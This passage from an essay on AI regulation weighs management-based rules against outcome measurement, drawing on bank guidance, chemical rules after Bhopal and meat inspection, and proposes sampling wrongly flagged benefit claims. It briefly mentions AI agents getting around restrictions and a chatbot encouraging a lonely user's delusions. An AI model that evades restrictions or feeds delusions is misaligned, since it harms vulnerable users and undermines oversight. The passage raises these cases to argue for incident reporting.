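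Bank guidance is therefore better evidence for controls on models that can harm their owners than on those that mainly harm other people. A bank that ignores a bad default forecast may lose millions, but the council loses very little when its tool delays an honest claimant's rent, unless a contract, court or regulator makes the delay expensive.

Some AI harms, such as wrongly flagged claims or unauthorised changes to bank details, are fairly easy to count if an organisation chooses to, but others have no agreed measure. For example, a chatbot may encourage a lonely user's delusions over several months, and people may never discover that an agency used a model to piece together their movements. The numbers of accounts closed or assessments completed are poor measures of either harm.

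The argument for management-based regulation is strongest when results are hard to measure, but that is also when it is hardest to find out whether the regulation works. Coglianese and Lazer recognise a related problem, that the conditions that prevent the government from setting other kinds of standard may also prevent it from judging what good management is. An AI regulator could therefore approve a company's well-organised files without knowing whether the company had made anyone safer.

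It is even harder to tell whether rules prevent rare disasters. The American chemical rules followed the 1984 accident at Bhopal in India, which killed more than 2,000 people. A country could go decades without such an accident whether or not its rules were any good. Chemical plant operators learn more from smaller incidents, which they must consider in their plans. Incidents in which AI agents got around a restriction without causing serious damage could serve the same purpose if companies had to report them in a consistent way.

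Meat inspection suggests a way to measure more ordinary harms. Laboratory tests were too slow to approve each shipment, but they could track contamination across the industry. A regulator could likewise take a random sample of benefit claims from councils that use screening tools, have experts recheck them, and publish the share that the tools had wrongly flagged. The results would come too late to help most of the sampled claimants, but they would show whether the error rate fell after a new rule took effect.

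Checking 1,000 claims before the rule and another 1,000 after it would probably be enough to detect a fall from 9% to 5%. Detecting a fall from 5% to 4% with the same confidence would take more than 10,000 claims each time. A comparison with councils not yet subject to the rule would help to separate the rule's effect from that of other changes, such as better models.

The regulator would also have to start collecting baseline data before the rule applied, as the USDA did with Salmonella. The EU's duty to assess effects on fundamental rights does not apply until December 2027, so European authorities still have about a year to do this.
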